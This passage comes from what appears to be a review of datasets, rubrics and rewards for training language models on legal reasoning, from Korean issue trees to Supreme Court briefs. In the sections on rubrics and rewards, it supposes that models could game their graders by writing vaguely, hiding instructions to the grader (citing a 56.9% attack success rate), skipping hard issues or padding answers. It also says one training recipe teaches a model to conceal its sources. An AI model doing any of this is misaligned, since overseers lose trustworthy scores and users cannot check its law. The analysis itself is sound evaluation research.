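| Same side, second most important fact deleted | 3.06 | 2.69 | 2.63 |
| Same side, least important fact deleted | 3.13 | 2.75 | 2.69 |
| Support the losing side | 2.42 | 2.17 | 2.25 |

Han and colleagues report that more than 60% of frontier models' outputs contained invalid arguments and more than 53% contained irrelevant citations. They do not explain how they calculated these shares from the scores. The shares are plausible, though, because under the scoring guide an answer can get 3 out of 4 for citations when only about half the cases it cites are relevant.

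The errors that the annotators described would matter to a litigant. The most common were misstated facts and quotations without a source, followed by circular reasoning. In an Idaho case, o3 analysed whether a judgment the parties had agreed to was enforceable, but missed that such judgments cannot be appealed. In a South Dakota case, GPT-4o correctly stated that two kinds of serious misconduct mean the same thing in that state, but cited no authority for it. In a Hawaii case, it added the words "vast majority" to an expert's testimony.

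### How hard was the losing side?

Han and colleagues conclude that arguing for the losing side is significantly harder for models, but their data support this less strongly than the averages suggest. Although the paper reports 50 answers for each side, its percentages for each score fit 24 answers for the court's side and 12 for the losing side. On each measure, two of the 12 scored zero. These are probably the same two answers, since an answer without citations scores zero on every measure under the scoring guide.

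Without the two zeros, the losing side's averages would be 2.9, 2.6 and 2.7, still below the scores for the court's side but about the same as the scores with a fact deleted. The losing side may also have had the weaker case. If so, even a perfect lawyer would have scored lower on argument validity. A fair comparison would also have scored answers written by lawyers for both sides.

The test that deletes facts has a similar problem. If a model understands why the court ruled as it did, deleting a trivial fact should barely change its answer. But deleting the least important fact lowered scores by more than half as much as deleting the most important one. Something else must have lowered the scores, perhaps the added instruction not to repeat the court's approach.

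The annotators agreed on 67% to 92% of scores, depending on the system and the measure. These figures are not corrected for chance. Model graders were not a good substitute. On GPT-4o's ordinary answers, Claude 3.7's scores for argument validity did not correlate with the annotators'. On the answers for the losing side, the correlation was 0.81, but two obvious failures among the 12 answers would explain some of that.

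The systems are several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The task is still useful, because a model that can only argue for the side that won may be repeating the opinion. A developer could also train on the task by pairing each case's facts with the majority's reasoning when the model is told to defend the result, and with the dissent's when it is told to oppose it.

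### Cases the model already knows

A law student asked who owns a hunted fox will remember *Pierson v. Post* and answer "Pierson". A language model will give the same answer, since the case appears in many textbooks and websites. To test whether either has learned the rule, an examiner has to change the facts, for instance by having Post's hounds mortally wound the fox before Pierson arrives.

The study of legal philosophy suggests how large this problem may be. Without any profile, the ten models gave the Supreme Court's answer in 91% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 97%. The statistical model that Katz, Bommarito and Blackman built in 2017 predicted about 70% of the Court's decisions correctly. The two studies used different questions and different sets of cases, but every case in the newer one had a dissent, so those cases were probably harder than average.

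Memory is the most likely explanation for much of the difference, because the cases run only to June 2025 and people have written about all of them at length. Some of the models' success could also come from better legal reasoning, or from fact summaries that hint at the result. Testing the models on cases decided after their training data ended, using summaries written before the Court ruled, could separate these explanations.

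CourtReasoner's rules against citing the original case were meant to deal with the same problem. Han and colleagues admit they cannot rule out leaks, because the opinions are online and a model can reuse an argument without citing its source. In training, a model could be rewarded for recalling a famous opinion when the developer thinks it has reasoned its way to the answer. Using obscure cases and altering the facts both reduce that risk.

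### Machine-written text in court records

Opinions and filings used to be a record of how people argue, but some filings now appear to be drafted with AI. In November 2026, Stanford researchers reported signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) they examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar figure for San Francisco and notes that the study left out debt collection cases. Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026) reports that the share among Santa Clara complaints filed by people without a lawyer rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026.

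Such figures depend heavily on the method. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, the researchers' own account, reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Legal writing is repetitive and uses a narrow vocabulary, which gives a detector fewer cues. The researchers therefore collected filings with invented citations, which they could be confident were written with AI. They then estimated how many new complaints were closer to those filings than to complaints from before ChatGPT.

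This is a sensible way to calibrate a detector, but people who file invented citations are probably the least careful users of AI. A detector may miss a model's draft that a lawyer has edited thoroughly. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. According to the same paper, detectors also wrongly flag the writing of non-native English speakers more often.

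Federal courts show the same trend. In *Pro Se Automation*, Shah and Levy tested a sample of 1,600 complaints and found that the share flagged as AI-written rose from near zero to over 18% in 2026. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that the sample came from CourtListener, so developers who download filings from that site will collect some of this text.

The evidence on opinions is much thinner. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges and received 112 replies. Most respondents had used AI in their work, but only 1.8% (about two judges) said they used it to draft orders or opinions and 2.7% (about three) to edit them, according to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026). The true rate could be higher, because judges who rely on AI may have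 been less willing to reply, and judges may not know what their clerks do. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) mentions an informal analysis that looked for AI-written text in federal opinions on CourtListener, but does not report how much it found.

The rate will probably rise. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, one of the survey's authors, wrote a 130-page order in the usual way, then had an AI tool draft the findings of fact for comparison. He told Bloomberg Government that with the AI draft, he could have issued a checked ruling in two months instead of ten (*Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*). Other judges have been less careful. In October 2026, an appeals court reassigned a Mississippi case after the judge's orders cited a case that does not exist (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated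 parties*).

Judges can also cite AI text openly. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes an appeal, also called *Ross* but unrelated to the Westlaw dispute, in which the majority and the dissent cited competing ChatGPT answers. They disagreed about whether the danger of leaving a living creature in a hot car is common knowledge. A model trained on that opinion would learn from another model's answers with a court's authority behind them.

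An opinion that a judge has checked and stands behind is still a public justification, whether a clerk or a model wrote the first draft. The risks are text that nobody checked and models that learn legal reasoning from the output of earlier models, whose patterns and errors would then look like established practice. Developers can guard against this by recording the date of every document and keeping a reference set from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Caselaw Access Project would work as a reference set because its cases stop in 2020, but a model trained on it alone would have no data on later law.

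## Judgments turned into grading rubrics and training rewards

A developer can use a court's opinion as text for a model to imitate, or as the answer key for reinforcement learning. The second use requires a way to compare the model's reasons with the court's. The crudest method is to count the words they share. *LegalChainReasoner* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to reproduce the reasoning and sentence in Chinese criminal judgments, and scores the results largely by overlap with the court's text. Word overlap is a poor measure of legal quality. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, cites a study of legal summaries in which experts' scores had a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.21 with ROUGE, a common overlap measure. The main alternative is to break the judgment into a rubric and check the model's answer against each point.

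### An insurance claim as a tree

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) turns 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments into grading rubrics. The dataset is called LEGIT, and 300 of its cases are kept for testing. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, read each judgment, wrote a description of the facts and arranged the dispute as a tree of issues. Each issue consists of a party's argument and the court's conclusion on it. The plaintiff's claim and the court's final order are at the top, and the smaller questions that settle each issue are below it.

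In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sued the insurer for payment after the insured person died. The insurer had to pay only if the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. A paramedic's report pointed to choking, which would count as external. But the deceased had fainted after drinking on several earlier occasions, which pointed to an existing medical condition. The court dismissed the claim.

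A model receives the facts and the claim, predicts the final order and gives its reasons. A model grader then checks whether the answer raised each issue and whether it reached the court's conclusion. If the tree has *N* issues below the top, the score out of 10 is

5 × (1 if the final order is right, otherwise 0) + (2/*N*) × (issues covered) + (3/*N*) × (issues covered and decided as the court decided them).

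Suppose a simplified tree for this case has four issues: whether the death was an insured accident, and whether it was sudden, fortuitous and external. Suppose the court found that it was sudden and fortuitous but not external. An answer then earns 0.5 points for each issue it covers and another 0.75 for each one it decides correctly.

| Answer | Final order | Coverage | Correctness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
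| Dismisses the claim and agrees with the court on all four issues | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Dismisses it, saying only that the death was not an insured accident | 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 6.25 |
| Dismisses it without reasons | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Orders payment after discussing all four issues, because it blames choking | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

OpenAI's o3 made the mistake in the last row when it analysed the real case. EXAONE 3.5, a small Korean model, never listed the three conditions.

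Under this formula, a correct result without reasons scores higher than a careful analysis with one mistake. Lee and colleagues give the final order the most points because predicting it is the basic aim of the task. Those weights suit outcome prediction better than justification. The beneficiaries would learn more from the last answer than from the third, because the last answer at least identifies the question that decided their case.

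The rubric also checks conclusions rather than reasons. An answer that found the death was not external because the insurer has a good reputation would still earn full credit on that issue. LEGIT's reward is in effect a collection of small outcome rewards, one for each issue, but it is still much harder to satisfy by accident than a single outcome reward. Model C, which used only the law firm to predict outcomes in the example of a hundred appeals, would also have to identify which arguments mattered and reach the court's conclusion on each.

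### What the lawyers agreed on

Seven Korean lawyers, working in two separate groups, graded answers to 44 of the test cases, which contained 300 issues. The groups' scores agreed at 0.87 (1 would be perfect). The strongest model graders, from OpenAI and Google, agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74, while the smallest version tested of Google's open Gemma 3 model agreed at only 0.20. The strongest graders did far better here than the model graders in the study of freedom of expression, which agreed only weakly with law students, probably because the graders here had much narrower questions to answer.

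The figure of 0.87 shows that the rubric is clear, but not that it measures good reasoning. Lee and colleagues asked the lawyers whether an answer raised a listed issue and reached the listed conclusion, not whether it was well argued. Half of the score also depends on the final order, which is easy to check.

Where the model graders disagreed with the lawyers, they were usually too lenient, accepting a legal concept that resembled the right one. A model in training could learn to exploit this by writing vaguely. It could also learn to hide instructions to the grader in its answers. In a test that Nagl cites, this worked in 56.9% of attacks on rubric-based graders.

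GPT-4.1 did best of the 12 models that Lee and colleagues tested, averaging 5.71 out of 10. These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably do better. The tested models' mistakes tended to spread up the tree. A model that missed every smaller question under an issue was much less likely to decide that issue as the court had, and deciding a smaller question wrongly reduced that likelihood even more than missing it. *JurisBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in Chinese traffic accident cases, where models did markedly worse when errors could carry over from one stage of the analysis to the next.

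### Rewarding the issues or only the result

Lee and colleagues then used the score as a reward to train Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. They used one model as the grader during training and a different one for the test. For comparison, they trained the same model with an outcome reward of 10 points for the right final order and nothing otherwise.

| Model | Average LEGIT score |
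|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B before training | 4.02 |
| Trained on the final order only | 4.31 |
| Trained on the full rubric | 4.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B, a larger model without this training | 4.82 |

A model trained on the rubric ought to do better on a test that uses the same rubric. More surprisingly, it also predicted final orders more accurately than the model rewarded only for predicting them. Partial credit is a likely reason. A model that wrongly orders the insurer to pay gets zero from an outcome reward, with no indication of which step failed. Under the rubric, it would still get credit for spotting the three conditions. However, Lee and colleagues ran each kind of training only once because of the cost, so some of the difference could be luck. The rubric training also took more than twice as long (41.6 hours against 18.6).

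LEGIT measures reasoning differently from the study of GPT-5.4 at the European Court, which would explain why their results seem to conflict. In the European Court study, students rated how comprehensive the reasoning was, and their ratings were almost unrelated to whether the prediction was right. LEGIT counts reasoning as correct when it reaches the court's conclusions, and an answer that agrees with the court on all the smaller issues will nearly always agree with it on the result too.

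After training on the rubric, the model's final orders and its conclusions on the issues improved, but its issue coverage fell, even though the formula never deducts points for raising an issue. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the way mistakes spread, and the formula shows how that could happen. In a case with seven issues, raising one earns 2/7, or about 0.29 points, and deciding it correctly earns another 3/7, or about 0.43. If the model gets that issue right half the time, raising it is worth about 0.5 points on average. A correct final order is worth 5 points, so if raising the issue lowers the chance of a correct order by more than 10 percentage points, the model scores better by leaving it out.

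A model learns to avoid the difficult issues in this way, and those are often the ones the loser cares about. The family in the insurance case would want to know why the paramedic's report did not settle the matter, but a model that had learned to skip that question could still predict correctly that they would lose.

Retrieval improved all three parts of the score. Lee and colleagues searched a pool of the statutes and precedents cited in the dataset and gave the model ten of them with each case, which raised its average score by about 0.4 points. Retrieval doesn't change the reward, so it doesn't train the model to avoid hard issues. A retrieved statute that lists three conditions shows the model that it should discuss all three and provides the rule for deciding them.

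That cannot be the whole explanation, because a simple word-matching search found only about 4% of the sources the court had cited, yet it raised scores by roughly 0.4 points for each of the three models tested. Lee and colleagues suggest that putting any legal text in front of a model prompts it to write more like a lawyer. Relevant law also helps, since giving the models the court's actual citations raised their scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues expect retrieval and rubric training to work well together but did not test the combination.

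A developer could try to restore coverage by giving it some of the points now awarded for the final order. But LEGIT has no penalty for irrelevant issues, so a model could then earn those points by listing every issue it could think of. Adding a penalty would also punish sound arguments that the court never mentioned, because the grader would count them as irrelevant.

### Scoring each step

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalReasoner*, check individual steps of reasoning. They used GPT-4 to extract the disputed points, the court's reasoning and the result from 58,130 Hong Kong cases. Each step in a model's analysis then receives three scores between 0 and 1:

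- **Correctness:** does the step fit the facts and follow legal logic?
- **Progressiveness:** does it move the analysis towards the judgment?
- **Potential:** when a model continues from this step several times, how often does it reach the court's decision?

Only the lowest of the three scores counts. A second model learns to predict this score, and when the prediction is below 0.5, the system diagnoses the error and rewrites the step. With Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the full system agreed with the court in 80.27% of cases, compared with 72.37% after ordinary fine-tuning.

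The third score, potential, still depends on the court's result. In one case, a shirt company in financial trouble had sold quota rights for $5,500, and somebody asked the court to undo the sale. Experts valued the rights at $50,000 to $55,000. The court refused because the price of quota fluctuated too much for anyone to judge the sale with hindsight. A fair analysis would mention that the company had received about a tenth of the experts' valuation. But a model continuing from that sentence would probably often decide to undo the sale, so the sentence would get a low score for potential. If a developer used these scores as a training reward, a model could learn to leave out the losing side's best point.

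Shi and colleagues have evidence that the potential score is useful. People labelled 160 steps by hand, and the checking model agreed with them 85.7% of the time. Without the potential score, agreement fell to 78.3%, a bigger drop than from removing either of the other scores. A step that usually leads to the wrong result is often a bad step, but the score also marks down any strong argument that lost.

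The 80.27% figure may also overstate the system's performance. GPT-4 used the court's reasoning and judgment to expand the descriptions of the facts, so that they would contain enough information to reach the same result. GPT-4 and legal experts then checked the descriptions for hints of the outcome, but the choice of facts can still reveal it, as in the European data.

### Rewarding consistency

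Juris Policy Optimization, a training method for Chinese criminal cases that Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *JPO*, avoids both rubrics and model graders for much of its reward. The model writes four sections, covering the facts, the statutes, the charge and the sentence. The reward combines the accuracy of the predictions, the completeness of the four sections and the consistency between them. Consistency is the average of three numbers:

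1. how probable the chosen statutes are given the facts, according to a simple statistical model trained on past cases;
2. how closely the charge is associated with those statutes, according to a table built from past cases;
3. how typical the sentence is for the charge.

For the third number, Kang and colleagues fit a bell curve to past sentences for each charge. A sentence *z* standard deviations from the average scores exp(−*z*²/2). If sentences for one kind of theft average 12 months with a standard deviation of 6, a 12-month sentence scores 1 and a 24-month sentence scores exp(−2), or about 0.14. When a thief has a long criminal record and the law calls for 24 months, this part of the reward still gives 12 months the highest score. Another part counteracts this by rewarding closeness to the real sentence.

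"Consistency" here mostly means resemblance to past cases. The first number has the same weakness. A statistical model would probably link the logging statute even to the case of the man whose three cubic metres of timber fell below the threshold, because the description of his case contains all the usual words. A model could also earn the points for completeness by padding each section to its target length.

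Kang and colleagues acknowledge these limits, calling their rewards proxies that do not fully capture why particular facts satisfy a statute or why a neighbouring charge does not apply. They report that three legal experts rated reasoning steps from 800 test cases without knowing the scores, and that these ratings had correlations of 0.64 to 0.72 with the proxies. Those correlations are respectable, but a proxy that tracks quality well in ordinary answers can track it badly in answers from a model trained hard to raise its proxy score.

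### Within 10% of the real sentence

*LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains small Chinese legal models with reinforcement learning in five stages. The models first recite statutes, then identify the statutes that apply to a set of facts, answer multiple-choice questions with 16 options, predict judgments, and finally draft legal documents. In the judgment prediction stage, a predicted prison term or fine earns a reward of 1 if it is within 10% of the real one and 0 otherwise.

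Li and colleagues chose the margin to allow for judges' discretion, but it does this poorly. If the real sentence was 30 months, a prediction of 33 months earns full marks and one of 34 months earns nothing. The margin is a year either way for a ten-year sentence and less than three weeks for a six-month one. Two judges could lawfully give the same offender 24 and 36 months, yet a model that predicted the sentence not imposed would earn nothing. A model could earn many of these rewards by learning the usual sentence for each offence, whatever reasons it wrote. The drafting stage uses rubrics, but a separate model supplies them, so the model in training could learn that model's standards instead of a court's.

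Before reinforcement learning, the models learned from worked reasoning. Because judgments often omit steps such as identifying the disputed issues, Li and colleagues gave general-purpose models statutes, precedents and lawyers' instructions and had them reconstruct those steps. Another model then removed references to those materials, so that the reasoning seemed to come from memory, to prepare the trained model for users who supply no documents. But this also teaches the model to conceal where the law came from, which is bad for users who need to check its sources.

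Reinforcement learning raised the largest LegalOne model's score from 56.4% to 62.4% on a benchmark drawn from China's legal qualification exam. This shows better legal knowledge and problem solving, but it is weak evidence that the model can justify a decision to the person who loses.

### Labels from people

Software wrote most of the labels in the datasets above, but people labelled the cases in *AnnoCaseLaw* (Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues, 2025). Three final-year law students at Oxford, supervised by an experienced legal scholar, spent several months marking up 471 US decisions on negligence, which is carelessness that harms somebody. The students highlighted the facts, the history of the case, the relevant precedents, the passages applying the law to the facts, and the outcome.

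Because these parts are separate, a researcher can give a model some of them and withhold the rest. Given the facts and history, GPT-4o scored 0.47 out of 1 at predicting whether the court affirmed, reversed or did some of each. Adding the precedents did not help (0.44). Adding the court's application of the law raised the score to 0.70, which is still low for a model that has been given the court's reasoning. Sesodia and colleagues found that the models could rarely identify what a precedent had decided from its citation alone, so the list of precedents gave them little information. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones should do better.

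AnnoCaseLaw is a test set, and Sesodia and colleagues did not use it as a reward. If a developer rewarded a model for finding the highlighted passages, the model could learn the phrases that usually introduce them. After seeing examples, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro improved most at finding the outcome, probably because courts announce outcomes in standard wording. It would be better to hide the passages that apply the law and ask a model to write its own. A lawyer could then compare the model's passages with the ones the students highlighted, although 471 cases are too few for much training.

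In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The system drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it before issuing the final version. The association says that it trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by arbitrators. Those labels worked more like a rubric if arbitrators marked, for example, whether a draft had answered the losing contractor's main argument, but they only added more outcomes if arbitrators marked just who should win.

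### Rubrics or preferences

Lawyers can also compare two answers and choose the better one, without writing a rubric. Developers already train many models on such preferences. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality to 30 tasks typical of large law firms. The prompts asked for excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision, judgment and other qualities. Then 51 practising lawyers either scored the answers on rubrics written by legal experts or chose the better answer from a pair.

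| Measure | Choosing between answers | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the answer meant to be better | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments on each task | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rubrics did badly largely because a better and a worse answer got the same score on about three-quarters of the individual points.

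Lawyers' preferences identified the better answer more often than the rubrics did, but much of that advantage may come from length. The better answers were usually longer, and the lawyers may have preferred longer answers. Yang and colleagues tested this with 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which answer was longer. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' success above chance, assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. The lawyers had favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time, 16.9 points above chance. Removing the share due to length leaves about 6 points, so at equal length they would have favoured the better answer roughly 56% of the time, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. This estimate is rough, and Yang and colleagues rightly note that a longer legal answer may be better because it deals with more complications. Still,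 a model trained on these preferences could easily learn to write long answers.

Nagl also objects that the prompts in the comparison made every quality of an answer better or worse together, while real answers differ mostly in which issues they address, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences. Preferences come without reasons, too. If a lawyer prefers one analysis of the deposit case to another, the choice does not show whether the worse one missed the 30-day deadline or was just badly written.

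The two methods can be combined. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), legal annotators wrote rubrics based on reference answers, a model or a set of rules scored the responses, and people checked the resulting pairs. The researchers kept only the pairs where the person agreed with the automatic score. This produces clean data but discards the cases where a person thought the rubric had favoured the wrong answer, which are the most useful for improving the rubric. To train a model to justify decisions, it would be sensible to use rubrics to check which issues an answer addresses, and preferences to choose between answers of similar length that address the same issues. Yang and colleagues did not train any models, so their data can't show which signal would train a better one.

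### Good arguments that the court did not use

The most serious objection to all of these rubrics is that a case can have more than one good answer. Suppose the judge in the deposit case rules for the tenant because the landlord's list was late, and says nothing about the carpet. The tree then has only one issue, the late list. A model that answers "the list was late, so the tenant wins" scores 10. Another judge might have ruled for the tenant because the damage was ordinary wear, but a model that carefully argues this scores 5, the same as a model that gives no reasons.

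A model can also lose points for stopping once it has decided the case. In the insurance example, the claim fails if any of its three conditions fails. An answer that finds only that the death was not external and dismisses the claim scores 5 + 1 + 1.5 = 7.5. It loses 2.5 points for leaving out two questions it did not need to decide. Nagl shows that this is awkward to fix, because if the grader drops the unnecessary questions from the total, a short answer gets full marks for less work than a long one.

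Under German examination law, according to Nagl, an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, or penalise the same error twice when later steps follow from it. Nagl found no tests of automatic graders on either requirement. In one German benchmark, a model grader disagreed with people most about presentation and about results reached by a different route from the reference solution.

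Lee and colleagues left citations out of the score because a court can often choose among many valid ones. They found at least 25 Supreme Court decisions in their data that stand for the same point of Korean law, while each judgment cites only one or two of them. A rubric that required the court's own citation would therefore reject at least 23 acceptable alternatives.

They also reduced the problem by removing cases in which the judge has discretion over the result, excluding every judgment that mentioned compensation for damages, shares of fault, or pain and suffering. The remaining cases are more likely to have a single correct order, but the filter removes a large part of ordinary civil law, including most claims by people injured in accidents. The excluded cases would give a model practice in weighing considerations without a formula. Even in the remaining cases, the rubric repeats any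 mistakes the court made. Hart's complaint about scorer's discretion applies to every issue in the tree, and since these are trial court judgments, higher courts may have reversed some of them.

Rubrics can also produce scores that are too high. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a model grader had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for a professional exam. It scored three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores from 8 to 37. Adding up points for good steps does not work when one mistake ruins the decision, so rubric writers need to list such mistakes in advance.

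How serious the objection is depends on how the rubric is used. A rubric taken from one judgment can be plainly unfair as a grade for a single answer. In training, it pushes the model towards the grounds that courts most often rely on. That may serve a litigant well, because an argument that courts usually accept is a good one to make, but the model gets little reward for noticing an unusual argument that would have won.

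Developers can reduce this problem by adding the grounds in concurrences, dissents and appeal decisions to the rubric. Nagl recommends sending unexpected lines of argument to a human examiner, but this would take a lot of time at the scale of training. The lawyers in the LEGIT study took about nine minutes per answer. At that rate, grading eight answers to each of the 24,106 training cases would take about 28,000 hours. Lawyers could instead read only a sample of the answers that reach the right order but score badly on the issues, since sound alternative arguments would turn up there.

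Part of the difficulty is that LEGIT gives the model the facts and the claim but not the parties' arguments, so the model has to guess which points they raised. If the insurer never argued that the family had claimed too late, the judgment will usually not mention the delay, and a model that raises it gets no credit. A judge does not have to guess, because the parties file their arguments with the court. If the model had those arguments too, issue coverage would measure whether it had answered them.

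## Briefs and the arguments of both sides

A developer who wants to train a model on the parties' own arguments can find those arguments in the briefs.

### What lawyers put in and leave out

*BriefMe* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) observes that opinions tend to present the outcome as the natural conclusion from the law. They often state the losing argument in a shortened form that is easy to answer. The losing side's brief, written by someone who still hoped to win, presents that argument at full strength, with its supporting authorities.

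Briefs also contain arguments that the court never addressed. If the judge in the deposit case rules on the late list alone, the tenant's brief may still include the arguments that the stain was ordinary wear and that the lease allowed for such wear.

A brief is a poor example of judging because everything in it supports one side and it ends with a request. American lawyers may not lie to a court, and they must cite binding authority against their client that the other side has missed. But in an ordinary two-sided case, they don't have to volunteer damaging facts. The landlord's brief can describe the carpet for three pages and leave out the date of the list. The tenant's brief will probably include the date, but the decision appears only in the judge's opinion.

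### Getting hold of briefs

*AutoLAW* (2021), a project on predicting which precedents a lawyer would cite, had to train its model on opinions and test it on just two briefs, because briefs weren't readily available in bulk in machine-readable form. The US Supreme Court now posts its briefs online for free, and BriefMe contains about 3,700 of them, from cases argued between October 2017 and March 2024. The Pile of Law also includes Supreme Court briefs, but as raw text. Many other courts charge by the page or make their files available only through expensive subscription services. Private lawyers, unlike judges, may also own the copyright in what they write.

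The free Supreme Court briefs are unusual. The Court hears few cases, many about constitutional or administrative law, and does not decide questions of pure state law, which would include most disputes over deposits. Woo and colleagues chose its briefs partly because only the most accomplished lawyers appear there. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that submissions by people without lawyers differ significantly from those by lawyers, and that models are sensitive to the quality of the text they are given. A model trained on Supreme Court briefs would get little practice at finding the one good point in a bad brief, which a housing judge may have to do every day.

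Trial court filings are closer to ordinary disputes. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) uses 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022. The researchers used commercial providers to obtain filings from state courts and from PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system. Each case has one of three labels: the plaintiff lost (44%), won (22%) or settled (34%). Training on these labels alone would teach a model only to predict outcomes. A loss includes dismissal on procedural grounds, so a tenant with a bad argument gets the same label as one with a good argument who sued too late.

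### BriefMe's tasks

In a Supreme Court brief, each heading states an argument in a sentence, and its subheadings give the supporting arguments. BriefMe turns this structure and the citations in the text into exercises for a model.

| Task | Best result |
|---|---|
| Write the heading for a section | 4.3 out of 5 (lawyers' own headings: 4.0) |
| Write a missing heading where a marker shows the gap | 4.3 out of 5 (lawyers' own headings: 3.9) |
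| Find where a heading is missing, without a marker | Right place in 18 of 100 tables of contents |
| Find the case that a deleted citation referred to | Among the top five results 31.5% of the time |

GPT-4o scored highest at writing headings and tied with other models for the top score on the marked gaps. Woo and colleagues tested only one model, Llama 3.1 70B, on the unmarked gaps. It detected a missing heading in each of the 100 tables, but the researchers had removed one from every table, so a model that always reported a gap would have done as well. All these models are now old. Their scores for writing headings barely fell on 168 briefs published after their training data ended, so memorization probably doesn't explain those scores.

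The low scores in the table understate performance. A lawyer's outline can have several gaps, and a model gets no credit for filling a gap other than the expected one. Woo and colleagues also read 80 failed searches by the two best retrieval systems, and both systems had found at least one case on the right topic more than 75% of the time.

The high scores should be read with more caution. OpenAI's o3-mini assigned them using guides to effective brief writing. The human raters often disagreed, and Woo and colleagues suspected some of them of using AI, so one of the researchers evaluated the ratings and preferred o3-mini's. That is weak support for the scores. The guides are also about clear and persuasive advocacy, so a heading can earn full marks for an argument that the Court rejected. BriefMe can help train a model to argue like an advocate, but training one to reason like a judge requires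 linking each brief to the opposing brief and the opinion, which none of the tasks use.

### One case from both sides

Patrick Thompson took out three bank loans totalling $219,000, including one for $110,000. The bank failed, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US government agency, took over collecting the money its borrowers owed. As The Federal Docket's *Thompson v. United States* (2025) recounts, Thompson told the FDIC that he had borrowed $110,000 and did not mention the rest. A jury convicted him under section 1014 of the federal criminal code, which prohibits knowingly making "any false statement" to influence the agency. The appeals court upheld the conviction because it read the section as also covering misleading statements.

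At the Supreme Court, the two sides disagreed even about which question the Court should answer. Thompson's lawyers, Gair and Banner (2025), in *Brief for Petitioner*, asked whether the section covers a statement that is "misleading but not false". The government's lawyers, Prelogar, Argentieri and colleagues, in *Brief for the United States*, asked whether Thompson had made "any false statement". The first question is about the meaning of a word, while the second is about what Thompson said on the telephone or in a meeting.

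The Court answered Thompson's question. Its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, starts from the fact that section 1014 does not contain the word "misleading". Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* describes two further reasons. The Court presumed that Congress had left the word out deliberately, and a 1982 precedent, *Williams v. United States*, had required a statement that was "false" and not "true". The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), an outside group, also filed a brief. According to NACDL's *Thompson v. United States*, it argued that the broader reading would deny people fair notice of what is a crime, but the Court did not need to decide that issue.

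The linked documents yield at least four training items.

| Argument | Source | Court's response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that is misleading but not false is outside section 1014 | Thompson | Accepted | Text, Congress's choice of words, *Williams* |
| Section 1014 also covers misleading statements | Appeals court | Rejected | The same reasons |
| The broader reading denies fair notice | Outside group | Not reached | The text settled the question |
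| Thompson's statements were in fact false | Government | Left open | The appeals court had not decided it |

A developer could give a model both briefs and one of these arguments, ask for a ruling with reasons, and compare the answer with the last two columns. "Not reached" has to be a separate label, because a program that marked all the winning side's arguments as accepted would wrongly teach the model that the Court had endorsed the fair notice argument.

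SCOTUSblog records the outcome of *Thompson v. United States* as "Vacated and remanded, 9-0". A model trained on that label would learn that Thompson won, but the Court did not clear him. It cancelled the appeals court's decision and sent the case back to determine whether his statements were false, which was the question the government had raised all along. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but pointed out that the jury instructions had mentioned only false statements.

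Knowing the reason also lets a developer write variations of the case. If Thompson had said that $110,000 was all he had ever borrowed, the statement would have been false under any reading. If the section had prohibited "false or misleading" statements, his main argument would have failed. A model that had learned only that Thompson won would miss the effect of both changes.

### Courts that answer point by point

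Linking briefs to opinions by hand takes a long time, but some courts write in a form that a program can split up. The French Court of Cassation, which reviews lower courts' decisions for errors of law, answers each ground of appeal separately. *A Grammar of French Civil Cassation* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to extract 121,536 pairs of a ground and the Court's answer from 86,464 civil rulings. The ground failed in 69.5% of pairs and succeeded in 26.8%. The Court can accept some grounds and reject others in the same ruling, which a single label per case would hide.

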